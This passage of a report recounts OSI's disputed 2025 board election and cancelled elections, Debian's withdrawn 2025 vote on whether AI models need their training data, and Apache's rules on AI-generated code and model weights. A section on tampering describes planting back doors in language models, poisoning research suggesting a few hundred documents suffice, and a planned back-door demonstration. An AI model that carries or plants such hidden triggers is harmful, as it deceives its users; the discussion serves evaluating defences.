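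Candidates were surprised, because OSI had told them something different at two compulsory orientation meetings. Kuhn (2025) wrote in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* that Fontana had asked whether candidates needed to sign before winning. Tracy Hinds, then the board chair, confirmed that they did not. Kuhn and Fontana had expected to negotiate the disputed clause if they won.

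Kuhn and Fontana signed the agreement with their own changes. A third candidate, Bentley Hensel, did not check his email in time and returned the agreement late. OSI left all three out of the count. When Kuhn complained that OSI had tampered with the ballots, Maffulli answered that Kuhn and Fontana had not signed the agreement the board sent them, which everyone else had signed. Open Source Watch's *Open Source Initiative Election* (2025) quotes the exchange.

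Maffulli was right about the documents. OSI could also reasonably refuse to seat a director who rejected terms that other directors had accepted. But it could have done that without removing anyone from the count, by counting every vote, publishing the result, and then declining to appoint a winner who would not sign. By requiring the signature before the count, OSI avoided having to risk publicly overruling its own voters.

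### The count

Open Source Initiative's *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) gave these results:

| | Affiliate vote | Individual vote |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 2 | 1 |
| Candidates counted | 4 | 5 |
| Ballots | 48 | 159 |
| Valid ballots | 47 | 148 |
| Empty ballots | 1 | 11 |
| Winners | Carlo Piana, Ruth Suehle | McCoy Smith |

Piana kept his seat. He and Smith had defended OSAID and the public-support clause during the campaign. Suehle was president of the Apache Software Foundation.

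OSI used the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. A candidate who reaches a set quota wins a seat, and ballots for eliminated candidates pass to the voters' next choices. In the affiliate race the quota was 16 of the 47 valid ballots. Once OSI removed Kuhn, a ballot that ranked him first counted for the next name on it, so the published result doesn't show how much support he had. A ballot that ranked only excluded candidates would have become empty, which could explain some of the 11 empty ballots in the individual race.

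The individual poll was also small, with 159 voters, although OSI wants governments around the world to rely on its definition of open source AI. The result would have been weak evidence of what open-source developers thought about OSAID even if OSI had counted everyone.

### The petition and OSI's review

Ian Kelling and Aaron Wolf started a petition asking OSI to publish the full vote count, including votes for the three excluded candidates. Kelling is a systems administrator at the Free Software Foundation and sits on its board, and Wolf co-founded snowdrift.coop, one of the affiliates that had nominated Kuhn. In FOSS Force's *Petition Attempts to Force OSI to Release Complete Vote Count* (2025), Kelling pointed out that OSI advertises a vote as a benefit of donating, and said this was untrue if OSI won't count the vote. FOSS Force's writer also signed the petition, and wanted to know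 whether the excluded candidates had won seats.

OSI published a review on 21 April. It said it had found "limitations and corner cases" in its procedures, as in other years, and had revised them. In future, it would check candidates' eligibility before voting began, partly by asking them to sign a candidate agreement when they were nominated. It also promised to explain the voting system, which several members had said they didn't understand. The board had concluded from both the election and the OSAID process that supporters wanted better ways to give it feedback and hear back about its decisions, and that elections were poorly suited to this.

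The new check would have prevented the worst problem. If candidates had seen the agreement at the start, Kuhn and Fontana could have argued about it before anyone voted, and their supporters could have chosen someone else. OSI announced no plan to count the missing votes.

Forum member shujisado saw only minor procedural faults in the election and nothing that would have changed the outcome. They also thought some candidates had misunderstood a board's job, which in their view is to oversee the organisation, not to pursue individual agendas. They may be right about the job, but nobody outside OSI can check the claim about the outcome without the missing votes.

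### OSI stops holding elections

In September 2025 the Open Source Initiative (2025) announced that Maffulli would leave the following month to expand his work on open-source AI and data governance. Deborah Bryant, a former director who had also been its US policy director, became interim head. FOSS Force reported that some people thought the election had led to his departure, but offered no evidence.

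Bryant raised the question of elections with the board on 16 January 2026 and gave three reasons for not holding them that spring, according to Open Source Initiative's *2026-01-16 Board Meeting* (2026). Only one of the three staff members who had previously managed the elections together remained, so mistakes were more likely. OSI was about to hire a permanent executive director, who would find it hard to start work while the board was also changing. And in Bryant's experience since 2012, public elections had not made the board more representative, which was their purpose.

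The board invited Simon Phipps, who knew how the elections had started, to explain their purpose. He said that OSI had wanted large numbers of members to take part, to show that it represented the open-source world, and had not meant for a small number of people to choose the board. Josh Berkus was the only director to vote against cancelling the elections. Everyone supported setting up a working group on how to choose directors.

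In its public explanation, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) more bluntly called the elections "performatively democratic while being gameable and representative of only a small group". It didn't explain who had gamed them or how. The complaint about representation is fair, given the turnout. But OSI cancelled the election before trying the repairs it had promised in April 2025, so it has no evidence on whether they would have worked.

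Kuhn had suggested much the same thing in March 2025. He objected to advisory elections that gave voters the impression of power, and wrote that ending "the whole illusion" would be the most transparent choice. He did not object to a board choosing its own successors, as most nonprofit boards do, and thought this protected an organisation from companies that could buy memberships for their employees.

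All six members of the working group were directors when the board formed it. Suehle chairs it and Piana is a member, so two of the three winners of the disputed election are helping to decide how OSI will choose future directors. The board kept two directors, Chris Aniszczyk and Anne-Marie Scott, until October 2026 because there was no election to replace them. The working group asked for the public's opinions through Open Source Initiative's *OSI Governance Survey* (2026), which promised to keep individual responses confidential.

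### Who leads OSI, and the status of OSAID

Duane O'Brien became executive director of the Open Source Initiative on 13 April 2026. He had managed open-source programmes at the job site Indeed, PayPal and the bank Capital One. FOSS Force noted at the time that he had given no indication of his views on OSAID. Hinds's term on the board ended in September 2026. In December, O'Brien was still executive director and Suehle was vice chair.

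OSI has not revised OSAID. Its website menu still listed version 1.0 on 1 December 2026 (Open Source Initiative, *ATO 2026*, 2026). Staff presented the "status and next steps" to the board in January 2026, three months after OSI publicly discussed an update, but the minutes don't record a decision to change the text.

Lack of money is one likely reason for the slow progress. At the same January meeting, the board heard that OSI had little in reserve because it was late in securing its next grant from the Sloan Foundation, which had helped pay for the original process. In May the board agreed to hire Gabriel Toscano as its Open Source AI Fellow, provided the cost did not exceed "the funds on hand" (Open Source Initiative, *2026-05-22 Board Meeting*, 2026).

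In January OSI's licence committee was also still discussing ModelGo, a family of licences for AI models.

In autumn 2026 OSI began collecting opinions on OSAID's future through small meetings (Open Source Initiative, *Open Source AI Salons*, 2026). It scheduled the first for 21 October in Raleigh, alongside the conference where it had launched OSAID two years earlier, and another for 27 October in Barcelona. People from universities, companies, governments and open-source projects discuss how the definition works in practice and where they disagree about it.

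The salons follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This should help people speak freely, especially employees of companies that have no official position. But critics of the 2024 process used a public spreadsheet of named votes to find the mistake in OSI's count. If OSI revises OSAID based on the salons, outsiders will have no comparable record to check, and those who believe companies shaped the first version will find it harder to tell whether companies also shaped the second.

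## Debian debates whether a model needs its training data, 2025

While OSI was defending its handling of the 2025 board election, Debian's developers took up whether a model needs its training data, a question OSI thought it had settled. On 19 April 2025 Mo Zhou formally proposed a general resolution on models that come without their training data, and by early May three other developers had written rival texts. All four developers accepted that software in Debian's main archive must come with source code. They disagreed about what counts as a model's source code, so each text would have let a different set of models into Debian.

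### Mo Zhou's proposal

In *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), Zhou addressed models that have a free licence but whose training data (or the simulator that generated them) are unavailable to outsiders, or whose original training program is unpublished. His earlier drafts had called such models "ToxicCandy". Under the proposal, Debian would treat them as failing the DFSG and keep them out of main. Zhou left open whether the non-free section could carry them. The proposal does not cover ordinary programs, including those that run models.

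Zhou gave his reasons in an appendix, where he compared a model's data and training program to the source code of the text editor Emacs, and its weights to the compiled binary. He also thought fine-tuning was too narrow to count as the preferred form of modification. Some users want to change how a model splits text into tokens, for instance to support a new language, or how much text it can take in at once. Accepting fine-tuning as enough would shut out the few people able to rework a model at that level.

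This overstates the difficulty, because developers have added languages to downloaded models, and enabled them to handle longer texts, by training them further on other data. These developers do have less control over the result than the model's maker does.

Zhou's point about repairs is harder to answer. If a model turns out to discriminate against a group of people, only its maker can fix the cause. Everyone else receives a new file of numbers and cannot tell what the maker changed. Zhou also rejected the idea, central to OSAID, that a good description of the data is enough. He argued that someone who gathers similar data and writes a new training program makes a new model that mimics the original rather than reproducing it. Without the data, nobody can find out whether a language model was trained on GPL-licensed code. Andrea Pappacoda, one of the proposal's sponsors, later quoted a medical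 example in which a model identified a previously unknown biological marker of cancer, and researchers could verify the finding only because they had the dataset.

Zhou thought two cases needed no vote. A model without a free licence is non-free, and a model whose data, training program and inference program all have free licences is acceptable. But geofft (2025) pointed out in *Debian debates AI models and the DFSG*, a comment thread on the news site LWN, that many models fall in between. Anyone can read a public web page, so data scraped from the web are not necessarily "inaccessible", but Debian may have no right to redistribute them. The text did not settle whether main could include a model trained on such pages, or one whose training program needs Nvidia's proprietary software.

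Developers also read the proposal differently. According to geofft, Ian Jackson thought it obviously meant that the data and training code must be in main, which geofft found surprising for very large datasets. Stefano Zacchiroli had asked in February where Debian would put the data. Packagers could add the data to the model's source package, make a separate package, build a new hosting service, or link to someone else's website. Zhou did not specify an option in the text, although the choice would determine how much work the rule created.

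### Thorsten Glaser's stricter text

Thorsten Glaser had not realised that Zhou's proposal was heading for a vote. On 24 April he posted *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), arguing that Debian should require the same level of freedom from models as from everything else in the archive. He regarded a model as a derivative work of its training data, and the model's output as a derivative work too. He compared generative AI to "lossy compression followed by decompression", or to a compiler.

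He drew conditions from this for each part of the archive. Even for non-free, the maker had to have obtained and used the training works lawfully and respected their licences, and the package had to reproduce the copyright notices of all the works. For main, every training work had to be available, open to inspection and under a free licence, and main had to contain all the software used in training. Contrib could take only models that met every condition for main but needed something outside it to run, such as a driver for particular hardware.

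Glaser then required proof that the published material produces the model. Either Debian would train the model while building the package, or a separate rebuild from the same material had to give the same result. The two models could differ in some bits if experts judged that the differences had no effect on what the model does, as when two compilations of the same C program differ only in an embedded date.

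Glaser's best argument is that his proposal treats models the way Debian already treats some precompiled files. Debian ships those files without regenerating them each time, provided that somebody could do so using only Debian's own tools. Glaser wanted models to meet the same condition but, to save computing time, he would not require retraining them each time.

The copyright claim is weaker. When Simon Josefsson questioned it, Glaser replied that researchers had recovered recognisable training text from ChatGPT and that its operators had responded with filters because they could not make such recall impossible. That shows that a model can store some passages nearly whole, but not that every sentence it produces is legally derived from everything it was trained on. geofft wrote that no jurisdiction had yet decided the matter and that Debian would be binding itself to the strictest possible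 answer. geofft also warned that if Debian argued for a very broad idea of derivative works, companies could use the argument against free software, whose programmers often write compatible replacements for proprietary systems from descriptions of how those systems behave. Other readers liked a strict rule as a temporary measure, and one suggested that it expire after about five years unless Debian voted again.

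Under one clause, any work made with a generative model could be at most as free as the model itself, so code written with help from a non-free model could not enter main. Glaser thus put the rules for distributing models and for using AI tools into a single vote.

His third version, in May, allowed more time. Debian would treat violations as release-critical, meaning serious enough to keep a package out of a stable release, only after its next release, trixie. Packages that had contained the same model since the previous release, bookworm, would get four more years. Josefsson, who had suggested the generous cut-off, backed the text.

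### Sam Hartman's test of practical modification

Sam Hartman, who had argued in 2019 against penalising developers for being innovative, proposed a text based on what people can do with a model. He wrote in *Proposal Alternative* (2025) that software satisfies the DFSG's source requirement if its licence is free and "in practice we are able to modify the software we have".

Hartman listed three things that could count as the preferred form for modification:

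- the original training data;
- a base model, together with the data for any fine-tuning that the project has done, especially if users can swap in a different base model;
- in some cases, the model and the tools for training it further, if that is how the project itself modifies it.

As a safeguard, he added that weights would not qualify if the upstream project (the people who make the software that Debian packages) had a better form for making changes and kept it private.

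Hartman argued that training is so expensive that people who adapt language models usually start from the weights, and would do so even if they had the original data. He compared fine-tuning to working in Smalltalk, a programming system whose users change a running program and save its new state. He thought a lighter method called LoRA, which stores the changes as a small separate set of weights, resembled the patch files that the DFSG already allows. Russ Allbery, former maintainer of the backgammon program gnubg, had compared fine-tuning to calling a software library, which leaves the library unchanged. Hartman disagreed because full fine-tuning changes the weights themselves.

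The argument also covers models other than language models. In *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), a participant pointed out that many mail administrators run the spam filter rspamd, which learns from messages they mark as spam. They correct it by submitting more messages, which changes the weights, and many don't keep the old messages. In this case the weights are what people modify, and no company is withholding the training data.

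Hartman also wanted to help people build something maintainable on models that are legally free but hard to modify. This is the most attractive part of the proposal, since volunteers can do such work on their own computers. But the safeguard would be difficult to apply, because Debian would have to know how a company develops its models internally, and a company that retrains each new version from private data has little reason to disclose that.

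### Aigars Mahinovs's argument that the description is the source

In a *Draft* (2025) of a third ballot option, Aigars Mahinovs treated a complete description of the training data as the source, and the data themselves as an intermediate product, like the temporary files a compiler creates while building a program. He took the meaning of "data information" from OSAID but added a requirement that OSI had not made explicit: if retraining a model is impractical or prohibitively expensive, its maker must give users a way to modify the weights directly.

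Mahinovs defended this by arguing that data scientists "do not sit around modifying training data files" but change the rules for collecting and filtering the data and run the whole process again. For that purpose, he argued, a precise description is more useful than a terabyte of text, and it lets others build an updated model from newer material. Debian would also not have to store and redistribute other people's writing. He considered this lawful because he saw no direct copyright relationship between training data and a model, though he accepted that courts might require changes, such as protections against models that repeat their training text.

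Wouter Verhelst objected that a model is not free unless Debian has the right to redistribute everything needed to build it. Debian's developers sometimes ask whether a user stranded on a desert island could still exercise their rights. Mahinovs conceded that even with a data centre full of Nvidia processors, that user could not recreate such a model from Debian's archive alone, though anyone with an internet connection could. He thought a strict rule would be worse, because it would also exclude things like spam filters, virus definitions and star maps, which rest on knowledge from outside the archive.

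The comparison with compiler files is imperfect because a compiler can regenerate its temporary files from the source, but a description of a million web pages cannot bring back pages that their owners have changed or deleted. His account of data scientists fits text scraped from the web, but it fits a small collection of labelled images less well because people do correct those labels one by one.

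### Russ Allbery on source, tampering and consent

Allbery wrote no ballot text, but he gradually came to make the fullest case for requiring data. In April he thought the most consistent position was to call weights a binary and training data their source, which he described as "pleasingly ideologically coherent". But he doubted that it was practical, because the data are often enormous and of little interest to anyone else. He had often patched gnubg's ordinary code but had never thought of changing its training data. He also argued that many developers would have thrown the data away. Debian couldn't know that it had the real source without using the computing power to rebuild the model, and even then the result might not match.

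He also warned that people were thinking of language models and forgetting older, useful kinds of machine learning, for which the data might be easy to share. He saw "some babies in that bathwater", but admitted that Debian might have been hypocritical about such software all along.

In a long message after the proposal had lapsed, Allbery no longer treated the practical problems as a sufficient excuse. He wanted source code to let people inspect how the software was made, including how its makers chose and labelled the data, as well as change it. People can make some modifications with the weights but can learn almost nothing from them about those choices. He wanted this even if the upstream project had deleted its data, because he thought users should have more than the same access as the maker. Hartman's text could not satisfy him on this point, since a maker who works from weights alone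 has nothing better to share.

#### Tampering

Allbery's second concern was that a model's maker, or somebody who controls a small part of its training data, can plant a back door, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain prompts. A company could also train a model to praise its own products or those of firms that pay it. People with the training data could look for the cause and, at least for smaller models, remove it and rebuild the model. He considered the alternative, reverse-engineering the weights, far harder.

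Research in 2025 on poisoned training data supports his view of the danger. Experiments suggested that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to give a language model a hidden trigger, and that this number hardly grows as the model and its training set get larger. An attacker who can publish web pages may therefore not need to control any fixed share of the data.

The same result makes publishing training data look like a weaker remedy. An auditor would have to find a few hundred documents among many millions without knowing the trigger. An honest company could publish all its data and still release a model with a back door that someone else had planted through text on the web. Access would help most after someone noticed strange behaviour, because they could then search the data for the words that caused it.

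Data access also doesn't stop a dishonest maker from publishing a clean dataset and training on a different one, or from altering the weights afterwards. Only retraining the model would reveal this. Glaser required retraining, while Zhou's text would have let a model into main without it. Allbery's argument is therefore strong for a small model if Debian also retrains it. For a large language model, the data would make an investigation possible, but Debian could not afford to confirm the result.

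#### Consent

The third part of Allbery's argument concerned the people whose work goes into models. He saw copyright as a flawed but useful compromise in which artists control their work for a limited time, society may use it in limited ways without asking, and eventually it belongs to everyone. Training a cat-recognition program on other people's photographs seemed to him a fair use, because it takes little from each picture and does not compete with the photographers. But he thought that training a language model on novels breaks the compromise, because the purpose is to produce similar works.

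He rejected the reply that people also learn by studying others. Society gives people special rights to learn from art, and he saw no reason to extend those rights to machines, which in practice would give them to the companies that own the machines. He judged most software differently because it is usually functional and people need control over the devices they depend on.

For Debian, Allbery proposed to treat the licence on the training data as evidence of consent. This separates whether a model is ethical from whether it is free, two questions that people on the mailing list often merged. A writer might accept payment to let a company train on a novel without letting anyone republish it. Allbery would consider the resulting model ethical but not free, because users would not get its source. The cat recogniser would not be free either, for the same reason, unless the photographers agreed.

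He rejected opt-out systems as "a public relations campaign for ignoring consent". The objection also applies to BigCode's removal tool, however sincerely BigCode meant it. His own test is imperfect too, because a photographer who chose a free licence in 2010 agreed to copying and modification but probably never considered that a machine might learn to imitate the pictures.

### Four models under the four texts

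The table shows whether each text would have allowed each of four models into main. The first model is gnubg's neural network, which has unlicensed training data and a free but outdated training program. The second is a hypothetical language model under the Apache 2.0 licence, whose maker neither publishes nor describes the data. The third has its data, training program and weights under free licences. The fourth is the second model after a volunteer fine-tuned it and published the tuning data. "Inferred" marks a verdict that the author's text does not state directly.

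| Model | Zhou | Glaser | Hartman | Mahinovs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gnubg's weights | Unclear; Zacchiroli thought it could probably stay if somebody reran the training | No, unless the data get a free licence and a rebuild works; four years' grace (inferred) | Probably yes (inferred) | Unclear, because the training was partly manual and may lack a full description (inferred) |
| Apache-licensed model, private data | No | No; non-free only if the maker used the data lawfully and lists every copyright notice | No, if the maker retrains from its private data (inferred) | No |
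| Model with openly licensed data | Yes, without needing a vote | Yes, if main contains the training software and a rebuild gives an equivalent model | Yes | Yes, if the maker also describes the data completely (inferred) |
| Fine-tune with published tuning data | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Yes | No, because nobody has described the base model's data (inferred) |

All four texts would probably exclude the Apache-licensed model as its maker released it. The proposers argued at length about language models, but in practice they disagreed mostly about old software like gnubg and volunteers' work built on other people's models.

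Zhou excluded models with inaccessible data and approved models with freely licensed data. The data for gnubg are accessible but unlicensed, so neither position covers gnubg and Zhou's column is blank there. Hartman had said he suspected further training would work for gnubg, so his verdict is fairly safe.

The fourth row shows a difficulty in Hartman's text, which would judge the original model by how the company develops it and the fine-tune by how the volunteer develops it. Debian might therefore refuse the company's weights but accept nearly the same weights from a volunteer who had published a little tuning data. Hartman intended this, because he wanted to reward people who make such models easier to modify. But a company could also take advantage of this by arranging for somebody else to publish a trivial fine-tune.

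### What the proposal would have removed

Before any vote, developers wanted to know how a resolution would affect the existing archive. Simon McVittie asked how many models in main already matched Zhou's description. He pointed out that Debian normally expects changes to its policy manual to come with an estimate of how many packages will suddenly have release-critical bugs, and he thought a resolution that redefined free software should come with one too.

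Nobody knew how many packages Debian would have to remove if it required models to come with their training data. A developer named Ansgar predicted that the rule would remove Tesseract, which reads text from scanned pages, and the image-recognition library OpenCV, and possibly the speech programs Festival and Flite. He also asked about other numbers in software that people cannot always explain, such as the constants in encryption algorithms.

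Zhou expected that "nearly no existing AI model that is useful enough" could enter main, and that Debian would face criticism for it. He saw this as a temporary paradox. In the early days of free software, one programmer could write Emacs and then declare it free. Volunteers today can define a free AI model, but they lack the money to train one that is more than a teaching example.

He thought Debian could accept this, because people were used to downloading models from the internet. A strict rule would also spare the project from packaging files larger than 10 gigabytes and sending them to the thousands of volunteer-run servers that mirror its archive. This argument is reasonable for new language models but less convincing for Tesseract, which Debian would have been taking away from users who already had it.

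### The withdrawal

The formal discussion opened on 21 April. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists Zhou's text as the only option, with eight sponsors when he needed five. They included Pappacoda; Gunnar Wolf, who had favoured a vote since 2024; and Christian Kastner, who packages AI software. Thomas Goirand had promised to back Glaser's text, which he found much clearer than Zhou's, and Josefsson also backed it, but it needed more sponsors. Hartman's option also lacked sponsors. He had written it so late that he asked for them immediately, though he added that he would be delighted if Debian did not vote yet.

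Zhou could therefore have forced a vote on his own text, with "None of the above" as the only other option, but he withdrew it on 8 May. In *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025), he wrote that the community was "underprepared" and that a vote without real alternatives would be less convincing. He had good reason to think so, because developers who wanted to protect gnubg, thought weights were source, or wanted a stricter rule would all have voted against him, and the result would not have shown what Debian's developers believed.

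Zhou withdrew his text on the condition that it return to the ballot if the other texts found enough sponsors. Branden Robinson objected that Debian's constitution doesn't provide for conditional withdrawals. When a proposer withdraws, another developer can take over the text, and if it lacks a proposer or enough sponsors for 24 hours, it leaves the ballot. If only the default option remains, the resolution is cancelled. A condition would force the Project Secretary to decide whether it had been met, and Robinson thought the process was more predictable when the Secretary had less to judge. He advised Zhou to withdraw unconditionally and trust other developers to object if someone tried to exploit his absence.

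Less than three hours after Zhou's message, Hartman (2025) also withdrew his option, in *Withdrawing my option*, so that Debian would not "accidentally have a vote we are not ready for". The resolution lapsed. Hartman apologised that Zhou had spent months encouraging people to learn about the subject and then had to stop because they were not prepared. Allbery called the withdrawal the right decision and said that this often happens in Debian, because people don't engage with a question until somebody formally proposes a vote. He said that he had not thought the question through either.

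Before trying again, Zhou wanted to scan the whole archive for hidden models. His program would flag data files with more than 1,000 numbers, and file types that usually hold weights, for a person to check. This would answer McVittie's question. He also planned to plant a back door in a small neural network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, using only software and data already in main, and then invite anyone who thought weights were the preferred form for modification to repair the model by editing them. He estimated the work would take a couple of months.

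The demonstration would have been a less even test of the two sides than he supposed. Hartman would have fine-tuned the model rather than edited the numbers by hand, so a fair test would have to allow fine-tuning and then check whether the back door survived.

Robinson also asked Zhou to keep the discussion on the public mailing lists instead of moving it to Debian's annual conference, because he thought the project already made too many decisions in unrecorded conversations.

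### What the archive accepts now

The withdrawal left the decision with the FTP Masters. According to the Debian Wiki, they read the DFSG as requiring source for all packages, but they rarely explained how they applied that to unusual cases. Luke Faraone complained in *NEW review & revision process (or lack thereof)* (2025) that people could only tell whether a package met the guidelines by checking whether it was in the archive.

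That April, Thorsten Alteholz (2025), reviewing for the archive team, rejected Kastner's upload of llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. He asked how anyone could build the files in its "models" folder. Kastner replied that some of them came from outside sources and that nothing in the package used them yet, so he deleted the whole folder rather than explain how to build them. Alteholz had asked the ordinary question about source code, without relying on any special policy for AI.

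Since the start of 2026, a separate group, the DFSG, Licensing and New Packages Team, has reviewed new packages. According to Debian's *DFSG NEW Queue*, the team will cite a specific rule and publish its reasoning whenever it rejects a package. It has also promised not to "invent new requirements on the fly" and to take grey areas to the wider community before enforcing anything. Its published standards do not mention AI models. A model with a free licence and no training data is clearly a grey area, so the team would probably have to take the question back to the community, which declined to vote on it in 2025.

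Programs that run models do not raise this problem. According to Debian's AI mailing list, Debian accepted a new version of onnxruntime, which runs models made with many tools, into its archive in July 2026. Users were reporting bugs in Debian's llama.cpp packages the same month. Debian distributes the software and users download the weights themselves, much as Zhou had expected. Older packages that contain weights, like gnubg, did not have to change.

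Pappacoda told a conference in November 2025 that the position might shift as small models became cheaper to train. He noted in his slides that one project had trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, in 20 minutes. GPT-2's original dataset was 40 gigabytes, while the largest package in Debian was one gigabyte. However, a collection of simple stories that can also be used to train a small model is only about two gigabytes. He concluded that Debian could not retrain today's large language models, but that many AI models are not of that kind.

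The question came back in February 2026, during an argument about whether contributors could use AI tools. Glaser resubmitted his text, saying it now conflicted even more with the main proposal, and suggested working with Goirand, who wanted looser rules for non-free. If they could not agree, they might offer two versions that differed only on that point. Glaser said he had little time or energy for it and asked supporters of AI not to reply.

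Ansgar replied by quoting the clause on works made with generative models. He wrote that it would ban the Linux kernel, the programming language Python and the compiler system LLVM from Debian, along with everything that depends on them, and asked what the plan was. In 2025 geofft had expected the clause to affect a good share of casual contributions, but ten months later critics could name affected software that Debian cannot run without. Glaser had tied the release of models to the use of AI tools, so Debian could not adopt his rule on training data on its own.

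On 9 September 2026, Debian's index of votes still listed the 2025 resolution on models under "Withdrawn", with no successor. Debian's developers had voted that August on a separate resolution about the use of language models within the project.

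## Apache and Fedora make rules through committees, 2023 to 2026

Debian's developers withdrew their vote on model weights in 2025 and left the question undecided. The Apache Software Foundation and Fedora, a volunteer project that makes a Linux operating system with sponsorship from the software company Red Hat, had small committees write their AI rules and invite comments instead of asking all members to vote. Both communities adopted detailed rules on using AI tools, but they dealt with model weights mostly by answering questions from individual projects and packagers.

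### Apache's conditions for AI-generated work

Before committing code to an Apache project, people sign an agreement that each contribution is their "original creation". In *ASF Legal Committee Issues Generative AI Guidance to Contributors*, Roman Shaposhnik, then the foundation's vice president for legal affairs, pointed out that this promise was already hard to interpret before generative AI. Nobody was sure whether it covered a line that an editing program had suggested, or one copied from a programmers' forum. The legal committee normally settled such questions one at a time, but it decided that generative AI was too important, and the law changing too fast, for that approach. It published a single page of guidance in 2023, and Henri Yandell did much of the work. The Linux Foundation had encouraged several open-source foundations to keep their policies similar.

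Under the August 2026 text of the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Generative Tooling Guidance*, people may contribute AI-generated code on three conditions:

1. The tool's terms must not restrict the output in ways that conflict with the Open Source Definition, and must give the contributor enough rights to license it to Apache.
2. At least one of the following must be true. The output is something copyright would not protect even if a person had written it, or it contains no third-party material, or the contributor has permission to use that material and follows its licence.
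3. The contributor must be reasonably certain about any third-party material, either because the tool flags output that resembles its training data or because a code scan found no problem.

The committee admits that the third condition is not always achievable. Many tools don't report whether their output resembles their training data, and scanners only detect open-source code already in their databases. A strict reading would exclude much ordinary AI-assisted work, but the guidance doesn't say contributors must withhold their code when they can't meet the condition. In practice, the committee relies on contributors' signed promise and their duty to tell the foundation if they later find that a tool copied something.

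The committee also advises against relying only on the first option in condition 2, because courts haven't settled whether AI output can be copyrighted. But that uncertainty doesn't affect this option, which applies to code that would be unprotected even if a person had written it, such as a trivial one-line command.

Apache recommends, but does not require, that contributors name any AI tool they used in the message accompanying each change, so that release software could one day compile a record of AI use. It also explains an EU rule that took effect in August 2026, which requires projects to label AI-written announcements and web pages unless a person has reviewed the text and takes responsibility for it.

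### Cassandra tries to apply the guidance

In May 2025 a developer of Cassandra, an Apache database, noted that the project had no policy on AI-generated contributions and tried to interpret the foundation's guidance. The first option in condition 2 was tricky because Cassandra's developers are not copyright lawyers. The other two were hard to satisfy with confidence because contributors could hardly know whether they had met them. The developer asked whether anyone on the project already ran code-scanning tools.

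Other Apache projects offered few examples to copy. Hadoop, which processes large datasets, seemed to accept AI-generated work but ask which tool had produced it. People on the mailing list of Spark, another data-processing project, had given up trying to stop such work. The Cassandra developer suggested approving a few vendors that check their output for copied material, and listing them on the project's website and in the form for proposing changes. They also wanted to scan all contributions, including those written by people.

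The developer thought vendors had good reason to prevent copying, since Anthropic promises to cover its business customers against copyright claims. But such a promise protects the vendor's customers, and most people who download Cassandra aren't customers. Scanning seems the more useful half of the proposal, because it tests the code, whoever wrote it.

### Sorting the terms of AI tools

The Apache Software Foundation refuses to publish a list of approved tools, so each project or contributor has to read the vendors' terms. A newer page, *Generative AI Tool Terms*, would make this easier, but it is still a draft under review on the foundation's legal mailing list. Its categories are named after those in Apache's policy on outside software licences, which accepts category A, accepts category B with conditions and excludes category X.

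| Category | What the tool's terms provide | What the contributor should do |
|---|---|---|
| A-like | The user owns the output, or the vendor claims no rights in it, and no restrictions follow it | Go ahead, if the work meets the guidance's other conditions |
| B-like | The output is usable with some care, for example only on a paid plan or without a particular feature | Meet that condition, or ask the legal list about an unclear term |
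| X-like | The vendor owns the output, limits its commercial use or field of use, or imposes duties on people who later receive the code | Do not contribute the output |
| Terms not obtained | The contributor cannot find the terms that govern their account | Hold the output back, rewrite it, or regenerate it with a tool whose terms they have checked |

The draft classifies each combination of tool, payment plan, means of access and feature separately, so neither Claude nor ChatGPT would have a single category. A contributor who switched from a paid account to a free one would have to check again. This is accurate but tedious, and people who use several tools in a day are unlikely to check each combination, especially as vendors change their terms.

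Under the draft, restrictions are a problem only if they carry over to the output. A vendor may forbid its customers from using the service for many purposes, as long as the resulting code carries no such ban. The same concern led open-source bodies to reject the RAIL licences.

The draft also refers contributors to review results for specific tools. If Apache adopts it, projects would have something close to the list of approved tools that Apache has declined to include in its official guidance.

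### Whether an Apache release may contain weights

Apache seems to have no general rule on whether a release may include model weights, or on what a project must know about their training data. It tells projects that models need clear licensing and provenance, but doesn't say whether provenance means access to the data, a description of it, or just the name of the model's maker. In his 2023 conference talk *Category X for AI?*, Burch considered how Apache's licence categories might apply to AI models, but stressed that much was uncertain and that he did not speak for the foundation.

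Apache's projects faced the question long before large language models. In January 2013 the developers of cTAKES, which extracts information from clinical notes, wanted to ship models trained on data the public could not get. Masanz asked the legal committee whether they could include the models in a "convenience binary", a ready-to-run package offered alongside a project's official source code. Meanwhile, the project moved the models to SourceForge, an outside hosting site, as Chen recorded in *Move models and binary from the src/main/resources to SourceForge*.

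The committee's tracker lists the question as closed with the result "Not A Problem". According to the Apache cTAKES documentation, the convenience packages have included the models since version 3.1. Apache thus let a project distribute weights trained on private data 11 years before OSI used hospital records to argue for a similar rule. But the question covered only the convenience package. Chen had hoped to ask later about the source release, which is the one Apache formally approves.

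OpenNLP, a toolkit for analysing text, was a harder case. Its developers thought they had to offer trained models to stay relevant because competitors did. In February 2017, Kottmann asked the legal list whether they could train on a text collection with a restrictive licence and release the result under the Apache licence (*Training models for OpenNLP on the OntoNotes corpus*, 2017). He explained that training turns the text into features, such as a word's shape or a short sequence of words, and calculates a weight for each. The model stores the features and weights but no long passages from the collection.

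This explanation covers copying but not the contract. The collection's distributor could restrict what its customers build from the text, even if the model reproduced none of it. Kottmann linked to the licence and asked the list's members for their views.

The project later avoided the problem by changing its training data. A developer who signed as Jeff wrote a script that trained models on Universal Dependencies, a public collection of sentences that people have annotated for grammar, so that OpenNLP could distribute the models under the Apache licence. The first models covered English, Dutch, French, German and Italian. They split text into sentences and words and labelled each word's part of speech. The script could not yet train OpenNLP's tool for recognising names, because that tool did not support the collection's format.

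Apache OpenNLP's written procedure, kept with its code, treats a set of models much like a software release. Someone checks the signatures and licence files, and then the developers vote. Apache OpenNLP's *OpenNLP Pretrained Models* explains that each file's name includes the part of the collection used to train it and the software version. Apache OpenNLP's release notes for version 1.3 also give the number of training rounds and point to the training and test logs. Anyone who doubts a model can therefore get the same data, run the script and compare the results. Zhou wanted this for Debian, but OpenNLP can do it partly because its models are small and take little computing power to train.

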